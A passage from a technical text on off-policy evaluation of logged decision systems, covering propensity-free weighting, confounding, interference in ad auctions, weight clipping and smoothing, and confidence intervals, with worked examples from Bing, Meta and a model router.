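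Another common error arises when a later stage of the system changes the action. Suppose a ranker picks ad 1 with probability 0.7 and ad 2 with probability 0.3, and a budget filter then replaces ad 1 with ad 2 half the time. Users see ad 2 with probability 0.65, so an analyst who divides by 0.3 whenever ad 2 appears will overstate its value by a factor of more than two. The analyst can fix this by logging the ranker's choice and treating that as the action. The filter then cancels out of the weight, like the other unchanged steps. This works only if the ranker randomizes and the filter works the same way under both policies.

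### Estimating weights without propensities at Meta

The ad system that Malmir and colleagues describe in their October 2026 paper has neither kind of propensity. The rankers always pick the ad with the highest score. Caching, audience targeting and other unlogged operations then change what users see, and the log mixes the output of production policies that changed over time. The researchers estimate how much more common each *impression* (a context paired with an ad) would be under a candidate policy than it is in the log, instead of dividing one known probability by another.

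They first run every candidate on the logged contexts to see which ad it would pick. They label each resulting impression with the candidate that produced it and each logged impression with 0, then train a classifier to guess the label. With equal numbers of examples from each policy, a perfect classifier would satisfy

$$\rho_j(z)=\frac{h_j(z)}{h_0(z)},$$

where $\rho_j(z)$ is how common impression $z$ is under candidate $j$ divided by how common it is in the log, $h_j(z)$ is the classifier's probability for label $j$, and $h_0(z)$ is its probability for the log. If the classifier gives an impression a 30% chance of coming from candidate $j$ and a 10% chance of coming from the log, it is three times as common under the candidate. This ratio takes the place of the importance weight.

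The researchers use the ratios mainly to train a better outcome model, which predicts clicks. They average the ratios over all candidates, cap the result, and use it to weight the logged impressions in training. This gives more weight to the kinds of ads that the candidates would show. The estimate of a candidate's value is the model's average prediction for the ads that the candidate picks. A doubly robust version corrects this estimate by adding the weighted average of the model's errors on logged impressions.

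Malmir and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding when to trust these estimates. They define a candidate's *cold-start mass* as the share of its impressions to which a perfect classifier would give less than some small probability, such as 0.1, of coming from the log. Errors on the other impressions shrink as data accumulate, if the models are flexible enough. The error on cold-start impressions may not, and since a click rate lies between 0 and 1, it can be as large as the cold-start mass itself. With unlimited data, picking the candidate with the best estimate therefore costs at most

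$$2\max_j \mu_j,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the cold-start mass of candidate $j$. The factor of two appears because one error may raise the estimate of the chosen candidate while another lowers the estimate of the best one. If this figure is below the loss that the company is willing to risk, it accepts the choice. Otherwise it sends the candidates to an A/B test.

This rule is so cautious that a company following it literally would send almost everything to a live test. In the paper's simulator, the average cold-start mass was about 12% even in the trials with the most overlap, so the guarantee allows for a loss of at least 24 percentage points of click rate, when randomly chosen ads had a click rate of only 15%. The actual loss from using the weighted outcome model averaged 0.14 points or less, even with little overlap. The classifier's estimate of the cold-start mass was also off by 16 percentage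 points on average.

The simulator compared up to six candidates in each of 350 trials. The production test used five candidates and the logging policy. Each had served a separate share of live traffic, so the researchers could compare the estimates with measured click rates.

| Method | Simulator, low overlap: picked the best candidate | Production: picked the best candidate | Production: average error in value |
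|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with classifier ratios | 60% | 24% | 4.1% |
| Outcome model, unweighted | 67% | 36% | 14.1% |
| Outcome model, weighted | 81% | 40% | 11.6% |
| Doubly robust, unweighted model | 82% | 38% | 1.9% |
| Doubly robust, weighted model | 90% | 44% | 2.0% |

The simulator results clearly favour the weighted training, but the production results do not. The production percentages come from 50 random subsamples of the same data, so 44% and 38% mean 22 and 19 correct choices. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time. The weighted model estimated that the best candidate led the second by only 0.15%, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that these candidates needed an A/B test. The doubly robust correction made a much larger difference, cutting the error in value from more than 11% to about 2%.

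The estimate is valid only if the classifier has the right information. When the researchers hid the ads' features from it, it could no longer tell the policies apart, and its ratios all became equal. The effective sample size rose from 59% to 100% of the log, which looks like perfect overlap, but reweighting picked the best candidate in only 27% of trials, down from 62%.

The method also assumes that engineers can work out which ad a candidate policy would deliver, which is hard for the same reason that propensities are missing. And it assumes that an impression is equally likely to be clicked whichever policy produced it. That would be false if, for example, audience targeting used facts about users that the recorded features omit.

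### No hidden cause of both action and outcome

Among records with the same context, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well each action would have turned out. This holds when the system chooses using only the logged context and a random number. It can fail when the code uses an unlogged feature, when an employee overrides the system, or when users choose for themselves.

Suppose users choose between a concise language model and a thorough one. Half of them prefer concise answers. They pick the concise model 80% of the time and find it helpful 90% of the time, but find the thorough model helpful only 50% of the time. The other half prefer thorough answers, and their figures are the same with the models swapped. The log, which doesn't record preferences, shows that each model got half the requests and that 82% of its answers were helpful. If every request went to the concise model,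 only 70% of its answers would be helpful.

No test on this log could reveal the error. If all users had the same tastes, chose a model at random and found either one helpful 82% of the time, the log would look the same, and 82% would be the correct estimate. A larger log wouldn't help. Without further assumptions, the analyst knows only that the half of users who chose the concise model were satisfied 82% of the time. The other half might have been satisfied with it anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so the satisfaction rate if everyone used the concise model could be anywhere from 41% to 91%.

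Jin and Syrgkanis study this problem and propose adding a small randomized experiment and a simulator. In the experiment, chance determines which model each user gets, so preferences can't influence the choice. The simulator reruns each model on stored prompts. Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average rating that output $m$ received in context $x$ during the experiment. The value of model $a$ in that context is then

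$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p_{\mathrm{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,a)}\left[r^*(x,m)\right].$$

The simulator shows what the model would write, and the experiment shows how users would rate it. With enough randomized ratings, the company could just compare the models' average ratings. Scoring outputs helps when ratings are scarce, because a rating of one model's answer also provides information about similar answers from other models.

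The formula requires that the experiment assign models at random. The simulator must reproduce the deployed models, and their outputs must resemble ones that the experiment rated. Users must judge a given output the same way in the log, in the experiment and after deployment. The experiment's contexts must represent the population of interest. Finally, the user may affect the output only through the recorded context. This excludes most conversations, because a user's unrecorded state influences the later messages and therefore the later answers.

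In this approach, the log does not appear in the formula and serves only to reduce random error, for example by providing a first guess that the experiment corrects. Jin and Syrgkanis tested how much this helps, using summaries of 48 news articles by 20 systems. They simulated users who choose their own system and used a language model to score the summaries. They measured regret, the gap between the recommended system's score and the best available score.

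With 2,000 log records and 20 randomized ratings, regret was 0.0170 using only the experiment and 0.0128 using only the log. With 200 randomized ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. These differences are hard to distinguish from noise, because the experiment-only method's regret also varied from 0.0170 to 0.0140 between two settings that differed only in the size of the log, which that method ignores. The log-only method ranked second of six across all 48 settings, so confounding did little damage in this benchmark. The benchmark illustrates the trade-off between a large biased sample and a small unbiased one, but it doesn't show how serious the bias is in real logs, because the researchers constructed both the choices and the experiment.

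A second test, on software repairs, showed the problem more clearly. One method used the log to learn which features of a repair to consider, then used randomized scores to judge them. It did well when the score rewarded small, focused changes, which the features described. Once fixing the bug made up more than a modest part of the score, methods that used the logged scores directly did better.

### Isolation

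The isolation assumption is that one logged decision does not affect the contexts or outcomes of the others. Bottou and colleagues state it as a requirement that the model's external inputs, such as users' intentions and the stock of ads, are independent draws from a fixed distribution. But search pages share users, advertisers and budgets, so a decision on one page can affect others.

Suppose an advertiser pays $1 per click, has a budget of $100 a day, and currently gets 80 clicks a day. Reweighting might predict 160 clicks a day under a policy that favours its ads, but the budget would run out after 100. A policy that shows more ads may also raise revenue this week, but over the following months users may learn to ignore ads and advertisers may adjust their bids to the new prices. A log collected under the old policy contains none of these reactions.

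An A/B test doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same advertisers bid for both groups of users. Bottou and colleagues think it is probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at once. They recommend measuring other quantities that would reveal trouble early, such as how relevant human judges find the ads and how much advertisers gain from the auctions. If a policy raises estimated revenue but lowers these, its revenue may not last.

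Treating a larger unit as one record helps with fast reactions. If the analyst combines all the pages a user sees in a thirty-minute session, effects within the session become part of the outcome. Doing the same for several weeks of auctions is practically impossible.

To account for advertisers' slow reactions, Bottou and colleagues borrow a method from physics. They suppose that the company changes a setting $\theta$, such as a parameter of the scoring model, so slowly that advertisers always have time to adapt. They ask how performance would have differed if $\theta$ had been slightly different and advertisers had settled on new bids before the data were collected.

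The first step is to estimate what a click is worth to each advertiser. Let $v_a$ be that worth for advertiser $a$, $b_a$ the bid, $Y_a$ the expected number of clicks and $Z_a$ the expected payment. An advertiser who has chosen the bid that maximizes $v_aY_a-Z_a$ cannot gain from a small change, so

$$v_a=\frac{\partial Z_a/\partial b_a}{\partial Y_a/\partial b_a}.$$

If a slightly higher bid would bring 10 more clicks and cost $15 more, a click must be worth about $1.50 to the advertiser, which is the extra cost divided by the extra clicks. The published paper prints this ratio upside down.

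To measure these derivatives, the company needs random variation in bids, but it can't tamper with the bids that determine what advertisers pay. Instead, it can randomly vary its own prediction of how likely each ad is to be clicked. The engine ranks ads by the bid multiplied by this prediction, so multiplying either one by 1.1 has the same effect on which ads appear. The company calculates prices using the changed prediction, and analyses the clicks as if it had changed the bid.

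The next step is to find how the best bids move when $\theta$ changes. Differentiating every advertiser's condition gives a system of linear equations, whose solution says that advertiser $a$ changes its bid by $\Xi_a\,d\theta$. The total effect on a performance measure $Y$ is then

$$dY=\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial\theta}+\sum_a\Xi_a\frac{\partial Y}{\partial b_a}\right)d\theta.$$

The first term is the direct effect with bids unchanged, which ordinary reweighting can estimate. The summation term is the effect of the advertisers' response. For example, suppose a change reduces revenue by 0.5% at the present bids. If advertisers respond by bidding 0.4% more, and each 1% rise in bids increases revenue by 0.8%, the higher bids recover 0.32%, and the final loss is 0.18%.

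The method applies only to small changes. Advertisers whose ads rarely appear provide too little data to estimate their values. For those who bid extremely high to capture every opportunity, a small change in the bid alters nothing, so the company can learn only a lower limit on their values, and only by imposing a maximum bid. The calculation omits advertisers who don't bid now but might under the new setting. It also becomes unreliable when some advertisers can no longer find a profitable bid, since they may leave. Measuring users' reactions would require separate experiments. In 2013 Bottou and colleagues described the wider programme as not yet fully realized.

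### A stable environment

To use an estimate from a log as a forecast, the analyst must assume that the mix of contexts and the average outcome of each action in each context will stay the same.

The router's estimate depends on the mix of easy and hard requests. Half of the logged requests were easy, which gave a value of 77.5% for sending everything to the large model. If 80% of next month's requests are hard, the same policy will satisfy only 67% of users, although both models perform exactly as before on each type of request. The existing policy's value will also fall, from 74.5% to 64.6%, so the new policy's advantage will shrink only from 3.0 percentage points to 2.4. Such changes often affect comparisons between policies less than forecasts of a policy's value, because much of the effect is common to both policies.

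An analyst can look for past changes by dividing the log into weeks and comparing the mix of contexts and the estimates from week to week, but cannot see future changes in the log. If the mix is likely to change in a known way, the analyst can weight easy and hard requests by their expected shares. This weighting does not work for kinds of requests that never appeared in the log.

The estimate also fails when the same choices start to produce different outcomes. A provider may update the large model without changing its name, or users may come to expect more from every answer. The logged outcomes then no longer reflect the current model or users, and the company needs new data.

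## Dropping large weights and bounding what is lost

A log can meet all of these conditions and still give a poor estimate, because overlap only requires that the logging policy sometimes takes each action. If it takes an action very rarely, the few records of that action have very large weights. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) analyses a click log in which the largest weight is 12,500 and the effective sample size is 0.16% of the records. Bottou and colleagues deal with such weights by setting the largest ones to zero and then calculating how much value this could have removed from the estimate.

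### How large weights spoil an ordinary interval

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent records has a nearly normal distribution if the variance is finite. If the variance is very large, the approximation may only become accurate with far more records than the analyst has.

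In the earlier example, the router picks B once in 10,000 requests, so each B record has a weight of 5,000. Most logs of 1,000 requests contain no B record and give a narrow interval, about 0.285 to 0.315, that misses the true value of 0.70. A log with one successful B record gives an estimate of about 5.3 and an interval from −4.5 to 15. The nominal 95% interval contains the true value in only about 8% of logs.

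### Splitting the value in two

Bottou and colleagues choose a threshold $R$ and replace each weight $w$ with a clipped weight $\bar w$, which equals $w$ if $w<R$ and zero otherwise. The clipped value $V_R=\mathbb{E}[\bar w\,y]$, where the expectation is under the logging policy, is the part of the target policy's value that comes from well-explored actions (those with weights below $R$).

The rest of the value comes from poorly explored actions. The target policy chooses well-explored actions with probability $W_R=\mathbb{E}[\bar w]$, because weighting turns frequencies under the logging policy into frequencies under the target policy. It therefore chooses the others with probability $1-W_R$. If every outcome lies between 0 and a known maximum $M$, then

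$$0\le V(\pi)-V_R\le M\,(1-W_R).$$

This inequality doesn't require overlap. An action that the logging policy never takes simply counts as poorly explored.

The analyst estimates $V_R$ by the average of $\bar w_i y_i$ and $W_R$ by the average of $\bar w_i$, written $\hat V_R$ and $\hat W_R$. The *outer interval* allows for sampling error in the first of these:

$$\hat V_R-\varepsilon\le V_R\le \hat V_R+\varepsilon\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

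The central limit theorem is much more reliable here because no weight exceeds $R$. The margin $\varepsilon$ is the normal multiplier (1.96 for $\delta=5\%$) times the standard deviation of $\bar w_i y_i$, divided by $\sqrt n$. The formula in the paper's appendix omits the $\sqrt n$.

The *inner interval* covers the value that clipping may have removed:

$$V_R\le V(\pi)\le V_R+M\,(1-\hat W_R+\xi)\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

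The margin $\xi$ allows for sampling error in $\hat W_R$. It is one-sided because only an overestimate of $W_R$ would make the upper limit too low.

Each statement fails with probability at most $\delta$, so both hold with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Together they give the combined interval:

$$\hat V_R-\varepsilon\;\le\;V(\pi)\;\le\;\hat V_R+\varepsilon+M\,(1-\hat W_R+\xi).$$

A stricter version replaces the normal approximation with empirical Bernstein bounds, which the next section explains. Its confidence is $1-3\delta$ because the outer interval then needs two separate bounds.

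In the original running example, the router picks B 10% of the time, so A records have a weight of 0.556 and B records a weight of 5. With $R=4$, clipping removes all 100 B records. Outcomes are 0 or 1, so $M=1$, and taking $\delta=2.5\%$ makes the combined confidence 95%.

| Quantity | Result from 1,000 records |
|---|---|
| Clipped estimate | 0.30 |
| Average clipped weight | 0.50 |
| Outer interval, for the clipped value | 0.28 to 0.32 |
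| Largest possible addition from poorly explored actions | 0.51 |
| Combined interval, for the target policy's value | 0.28 to 0.83 |

The interval contains the true value of 0.70. Without sampling error, it would run from 0.30 to 0.80. A router that never picks B would give the same range, because clipping discards all the logged data on B. A log 100 times as long would narrow the interval only to 0.298 to 0.803.

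The method does much better than the ordinary interval when B appears once in 10,000 requests. A typical log with no B records gives a combined interval from 0.28 to 0.82, which is wide but contains the true value.

### What each width tells an engineer

A wide outer interval means the log has too few records, so the engineer should keep collecting data in the same way. If the inner interval is wide, the logging policy explored too little, and the engineer should change how the system collects data.

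In the example, the outer interval is 0.04 wide and the inner one is 0.51 wide, which suggests making the router pick B more often. If it picked B 20% of the time, B's weight would fall to 2.5 and clipping at 4 would remove nothing. A new log of 1,000 requests would then give a combined interval from about 0.64 to 0.81.

This advice is sound only if $R$ is chosen sensibly, as Bottou and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, $R=4$ is not a sensible choice, because 100 records are enough to estimate B's success rate fairly well. With $R=6$, the same log gives a combined interval from 0.61 to 0.87. The engineer also knows from the router's settings that no weight can exceed 5, so she can skip the inner interval and use the ordinary one, from 0.62 to 0.78. The interval at $R=4$ is valid, but most of its width comes from the choice of threshold.

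Malmir and colleagues make a similar division for estimates from an outcome model. Besides the cold-start mass and the model's error on other impressions, their bound contains a sampling term:

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $m$ the number of evaluation records. For six candidates, 20,000 records and $\delta=5\%$, the sampling term is about 0.012. The cold-start term was about ten times that even with the most overlap, so there too a longer log would have done little to tighten the bound.

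### The Bing reserve-price experiment

Bottou and colleagues published a test of the method in 2013, applying the random multipliers to Bing's ad reserves. Raising the reserves moves more ads to the less visible sidebar. The team logged 22 million pages over five weeks. The multipliers were log-normal, and their logarithms had standard deviation $\sigma=0.3$. To match the isolation assumption, the team assigned page views to the experiment at random, regardless of user.

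From this one log they estimated the number of ads above the results, the clicks and the revenue per page for a wide range of reserves. The spread of the weights determines how far such estimates can reach. If the average multiplier changes from 1 to $\rho^*$ and $\sigma$ stays the same, then

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]=\exp\!\left(\left(\frac{\ln\rho^*}{\sigma}\right)^{2}\right),$$

and the effective sample size is roughly $n$ divided by this number. It is about 65% of the log for reserves 18% lower and 16% for reserves 50% higher, but only 0.5% for reserves halved or doubled. The published inner intervals widen sharply outside the range that the multipliers explored. Revenue was harder to estimate than clicks because a few very competitive queries command high prices.

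We can also use the same log to estimate what would happen with other amounts of randomization. But if the new $\sigma$ is 0.42 or more ($\sqrt2$ times the old one), extreme multipliers become so much more common than in the log that the weights have infinite variance.

To check the estimates, the team ran a second, equally large group of pages during the same weeks with reserves about 18% lower. They report that the measured ads, clicks and revenue matched the estimates "with high accuracy", but they show this in charts and give no error figures. Malmir and colleagues' 2026 production test, which used estimated weights, had an average error of about 4%.

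The check was also easy, because an 18% cut is well within the explored range, where clipping removes almost nothing. The result therefore supports the reweighting but hardly tests the bound on the removed part. Both groups consisted of randomly chosen page views, so they could not be used to measure how users or advertisers would react over time.

A third group ran without randomization to measure the effect of randomizing. The random multipliers caused a small but statistically significant increase in the number of ads above the results. The differences in clicks and revenue were not significant, although a small loss of revenue could be hard to detect in such noisy data.

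Engineers usually want to know the effect of one fixed reserve, without any randomization. Reweighting can't estimate this directly, since almost no logged page has exactly the right multiplier. Bottou and colleagues extrapolate instead. Let $Y_v$ be the average outcome when the multipliers have variance $v$. If outcomes change smoothly with the reserve, $Y_v$ is approximately $Y_0$ plus a constant times $v$, so

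$$Y_0\approx 2Y_v-Y_{2v}.$$

Both terms on the right involve randomized reserves, so the log can supply them.

Many search pages have no eligible ads, so they earn no clicks whatever the reserve. The team gave these pages a weight of 1, which narrowed the inner intervals. Reweighting on the displayed ads instead of the multipliers narrowed them further, as a later section explains.

### Choosing the threshold and the maximum

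Bottou and colleagues set $R$ to the fifth-largest weight in the log and found that this gave "very consistent results in practice". They acknowledge in a footnote that the theory requires choosing $R$ before seeing the data. The formulas for $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ assume that the clipped records are independent, which they are not if the weights of some records determine whether others are dropped.

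The harm is probably small for Bing, where the rule removes about five pages out of 22 million and ignores their outcomes. Trying several thresholds and reporting the most favourable interval would be much worse.

The rule fails when many records share the same weight. In the running example, all 100 B records have weight 5, so the fifth-largest weight is 5. Clipping keeps only weights strictly below $R$, so the rule discards every B record and gives the same interval as $R=4$. The rule is better suited to continuous actions, such as the reserve multipliers, than to a choice between two models.

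A safer approach is to choose the threshold on one part of the log and compute the interval on another. *Clipped or Unclipped?* does this when training a click predictor, where the threshold limits the size of each training update instead of the weights. The analyst can also set the threshold from the number of records alone. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) uses $\sqrt n$ in its experiments, or about 32 for 1,000 records. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) instead picks the threshold that minimizes an estimate of the mean squared error. This is reasonable for a single estimate, but a confidence interval has to account for how the threshold was chosen using the data.

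The bound also needs a maximum outcome $M$ that is known in advance, and its width is proportional to $M$. Suppose 5% of pages get a click and the target policy chooses poorly explored actions 1% of the time. With $M=1$, the upper limit rises by one percentage point, a fifth of the click rate. The increase can be much larger for revenue. If the average page earns 5 cents but a page could earn \$50, the same 1% adds 50 cents, ten times the average. The largest revenue in the log is not a safe substitute for $M$, because a poorly explored action might earn more.

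Bottou and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the maximum depend on the context. If $M(x)$ is the most that context $x$ could yield, the upper limit on the removed part becomes $\mathbb{E}[(1-\bar w)\,M(x)]$. Searches that could never earn much then add little to the interval's width.

### Capping instead of clipping

Capping lowers large weights to $R$ instead of setting them to zero. Many papers call this clipping too. The bound on the lost value has the same form, with capped weights in place of clipped ones. In the running example with $R=4$, each B record keeps a weight of 4, so the estimate is 0.62 and the average capped weight is 0.9. The combined interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.86, slightly more than half as wide as the clipping interval.

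The estimate itself is still too low, with an expected value of 0.62 when the true value is 0.70. The logging policy also succeeded 62% of the time, so an engineer who looked only at the estimate would see no benefit in a change that raises the success rate by eight percentage points. When outcomes can't be negative, clipping and capping therefore favour policies that resemble the logging policy, just as missing overlap does. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns that a system trained on such estimates may copy the logging policy. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) proposed two less biased variants of capping and tried them on real recommenders.

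The cap matters less in some systems than in others. In Malmir and colleagues' simulator, caps of 10, 20 and 100 on the training weights gave nearly the same error. A cap of 1, which prevents any impression from counting for more than it does in the log, removed most of the benefit of weighting when overlap was low.

Sakhi and colleagues give a theoretical reason for capping. They derive a lower limit on a policy's value that subtracts a penalty for large squared terms. They find that replacing each weighted outcome $wy$ with $\min(wy,\,1/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, makes this limit as high as possible. When outcomes are 0 or 1, this is ordinary capping at $1/\lambda$. For other outcomes, the cap applies to the product of weight and outcome, not the weight alone.

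### Smooth alternatives

A hard cap gives all weights above the threshold the same value. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* argues that this loses information about which actions the logging policy preferred, and that the results depend heavily on the threshold. Several newer methods reduce large weights gradually. In the formulas below, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities of the logged action under the target and logging policies.

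| Method | Contribution of one record | Setting that restores the plain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capping | $\min(w,R)\,y$ | very large $R$ |
| Exponential smoothing | $\pi y/\pi_0^{\alpha}$ | $\alpha=1$ |
| Implicit exploration | $\pi y/(\pi_0+\gamma)$ | $\gamma=0$ |
| Optimistic shrinkage | $\tau wy/(w^2+\tau)$ | very large $\tau$ |
| Logarithmic smoothing | $\frac1\lambda\ln(1+\lambda wy)$ | $\lambda$ near 0 |

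Each setting trades bias against variance. Sakhi and colleagues, who proposed logarithmic smoothing, show the trade-off with two bounds:

$$\text{bias}\le\lambda S,\qquad \text{variance}\le\frac{S}{n},\qquad S=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{(wy)^2}{1+\lambda wy}\right].$$

Here the bias is how far the estimate falls short on average. Increasing $\lambda$ makes $S$ smaller, which lowers the bound on the variance, but it raises the bound on the bias. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the variance is at most $1/(\lambda n)$, however large the weights are.

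The policy's true value is also at least the smoothed estimate minus $\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This lower limit requires neither a ceiling on the weights nor a normal approximation. In the running example, with $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=5\%$, the estimate is 0.67 and the lower limit is 0.57.

In Sakhi and colleagues' 2024 experiments on simulated logs, this limit was closer to the truth than older ones. With 16,384 records, the gap was 3.5% of the true value, compared with 13.8% for an empirical Bernstein bound on capped weights. But the method gives no matching upper limit that the analyst can compute from the log. It helps a company avoid deploying a bad policy but, unlike the inner interval, doesn't identify policies that might be excellent and need more exploration.

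Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, adjust the average as a whole instead of each record separately:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{LSE}}=\frac1\lambda\ln\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda w_iy_i}\right),\qquad \lambda<0.$$

When $w_iy_i$ is very large, its exponential term is close to zero, so increasing $w_iy_i$ further barely changes the estimate. With 1,000 records and $\lambda=-1/\sqrt n$, one extreme record can add only about 0.03 to a typical estimate, about as much as it could under a cap of $\sqrt n$.

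They prove that the variance never exceeds that of plain reweighting, and that the bias is at most $|\lambda|\,\mathbb{E}[(wy)^2]/2$ when this expectation is finite. They also give a weaker guarantee for some cases where it is infinite. The bias disappears only if $\lambda$ moves towards zero as the log grows. In a test on random numbers with mean 1 and infinite variance, they fixed $\lambda$ at −0.1. The bias stayed at 0.16 whether they used 10 numbers or 10,000, but the mean squared error was far below that of a simple average.

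Their main comparison uses simulated logs of 1,000 records, each repeated 10,000 times. Positive bias means that the estimate is too low.

| Method | Milder extremes: bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Stronger extremes: bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 133.7 | 133.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | −0.001 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 1.959 | 0.396 | 4.232 |
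| Implicit exploration | 0.237 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 1.340 | 0.048 | 1.842 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.458 | 0.776 |
| Log-sum-exponential | 0.052 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.615 | 0.292 | 0.670 |

The log-sum-exponential estimator has the smallest total error in both settings, with logarithmic smoothing close behind. But the comparison is unfair to capping. For an action $x$, the outcome grows without limit like $e^{\alpha x^2}$, while the weight is $e^{1.5-2x}$. The most extreme products of weight and outcome come mostly from large positive actions, which have enormous outcomes but tiny weights. With $\alpha=1.4$, an action of 3 has a weight of 0.011 and an outcome of almost 300,000. No cap on the weights would change that record, whereas the two best methods reduce the product.

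The running example is a better guide for clicks and success marks, where outcomes can't exceed 1. The next table shows how the root mean squared error changes as B becomes rarer, with the same target policy and 1,000 records. The clipping and capping thresholds are $\sqrt n$, and the size of $\lambda$ is $1/\sqrt n$.

| Share of requests sent to B | Expected B records | Plain | Clipping | Capping | Logarithmic smoothing | Log-sum-exponential |
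|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

With 10 or more B records, none of the adjustments improves on the plain estimate at these settings, because the bias they add outweighs the variance they remove. Gentler settings would do better in the middle row. With about one B record, all four adjustments help, but even the best has a typical error of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

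*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) found a similar pattern in a benchmark of rules for choosing whom to treat under a fixed budget. When every propensity was at least 0.02, so no weight could exceed 50, capping at 50 or 10 made no difference on average, and capping at 5 made the estimates slightly worse. The error came from many moderately large weights rather than a few huge ones. When propensities could be as low as 0.005, capping reduced the median relative error from 0.111 to 0.090. A doubly robust estimator, which adds an outcome model, had a median error of about 0.038 in the same test.

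## Confidence intervals for a log of fixed size

Clipping is one of several ways to get a confidence interval from a log. The methods in this section use $n$ independent records collected under one logging policy, and they require the analyst to choose the target policy before looking at the outcomes. They differ mainly in how they treat rare records that could have appeared in the log but didn't.

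### The normal approximation

The usual interval treats the weighted outcomes $w_iy_i$ as ordinary measurements. If $s$ is their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

$$\hat V\pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

In the running example, where the router picks B for 10% of 1,000 requests, $s$ is 1.29 and the interval is 0.62 to 0.78, as given earlier. An analyst who only wants to know how bad the policy could be can use a one-sided limit, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645. The policy's value is then at least 0.63, with 95% confidence.

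This interval fails when important actions are rare, as it did earlier for the router that picks B once in 10,000 requests. If the router picks B once in 1,000 requests, a log of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no B record. A log with no B record, or whose only B record is a failure, gives the same misleading interval of about 0.285 to 0.315. If the only B record is a success, its weight of 500 produces an interval of about −0.18 to 1.78.

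| Share of requests sent to B | Expected B records in 1,000 | Actual coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 8% |

In the lower rows, nearly all the intervals that miss the true value lie below it. They make the policy look worse than it is when the outcome is a success, but safer than it is when the outcome is a complaint or a cost, which is the more dangerous mistake.

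In a log with no B record, self-normalization only moves the interval to about 0.57 to 0.63, which still misses 0.70.

*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem in 2,500 simulated runs of systems that learn as they go. When the systems kept their choice probabilities well above zero, 95% intervals had 93% to 95% coverage. One system explored less over time, which produced larger weights, and its coverage fell slightly short in two of the five environments.

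### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The analyst draws $n$ records from the log at random, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works for estimators that have no simple standard error, and skewed data can produce a lopsided interval.

However, a resample can contain only records from the log. If the log has no B record, neither does any resample, and the interval is again about 0.285 to 0.315. If the log has one successful B record, about 37% of resamples leave it out and the rest include it at least once, so the interval runs from about 0.29 to 1.8. Resampling doesn't remove an estimator's bias either. In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026), the coverage of bootstrap intervals around self-normalized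 estimates closely followed the accuracy of the estimates.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, holds for every sample size. If independent values lie between 0 and $b$, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more is at most $\exp(-2nt^2/b^2)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives a lower limit:

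$$V(\pi)\ge\hat V-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

Here $b$ is the largest possible weight times the largest possible outcome, which is 5 in the running example. With $\delta=5\%$ the margin is 0.19, so the limit is about 0.51. The analyst must calculate $b$ from the two policies rather than from the largest weight in the log, which would give 0.5 instead of 500 if the log had no B record.

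Hoeffding's margin is the same whether large values are common or rare. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the measured variance $s^2$ as well:

$$V(\pi)\ge\hat V-\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The square-root term serves as the standard error. The last term allows for logs that lack the rare large values and so have a misleadingly small variance. The 2 in $\ln(2/\delta)$ comes from splitting $\delta$ between two possible errors, an average that is too high and a measured variance that is too low. In the running example, the two terms are 0.111 and 0.043, and the limit is about 0.55.

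When B is rare, the last term prevents the error that occurs with the normal interval. With $b=500$ and no B record in the log, this term equals 4.3, so the lower limit falls below zero and is valid but useless.

The next table shows how long the log must be before the lower limit is within 0.05 of an estimate of 0.70.

| Method | B chosen once in 10 | B chosen once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 15,000 records | 150 million |
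| Empirical Bernstein | 6,600 | 750,000 |
| Normal approximation | 1,800 | 220,000 |

The number of samples Hoeffding's bound requires grows with the square of the largest weight, but the variance grows only in proportion to that weight, because larger weights belong to rarer actions. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance, which is why it does so much better in the last column.

### Empirical likelihood

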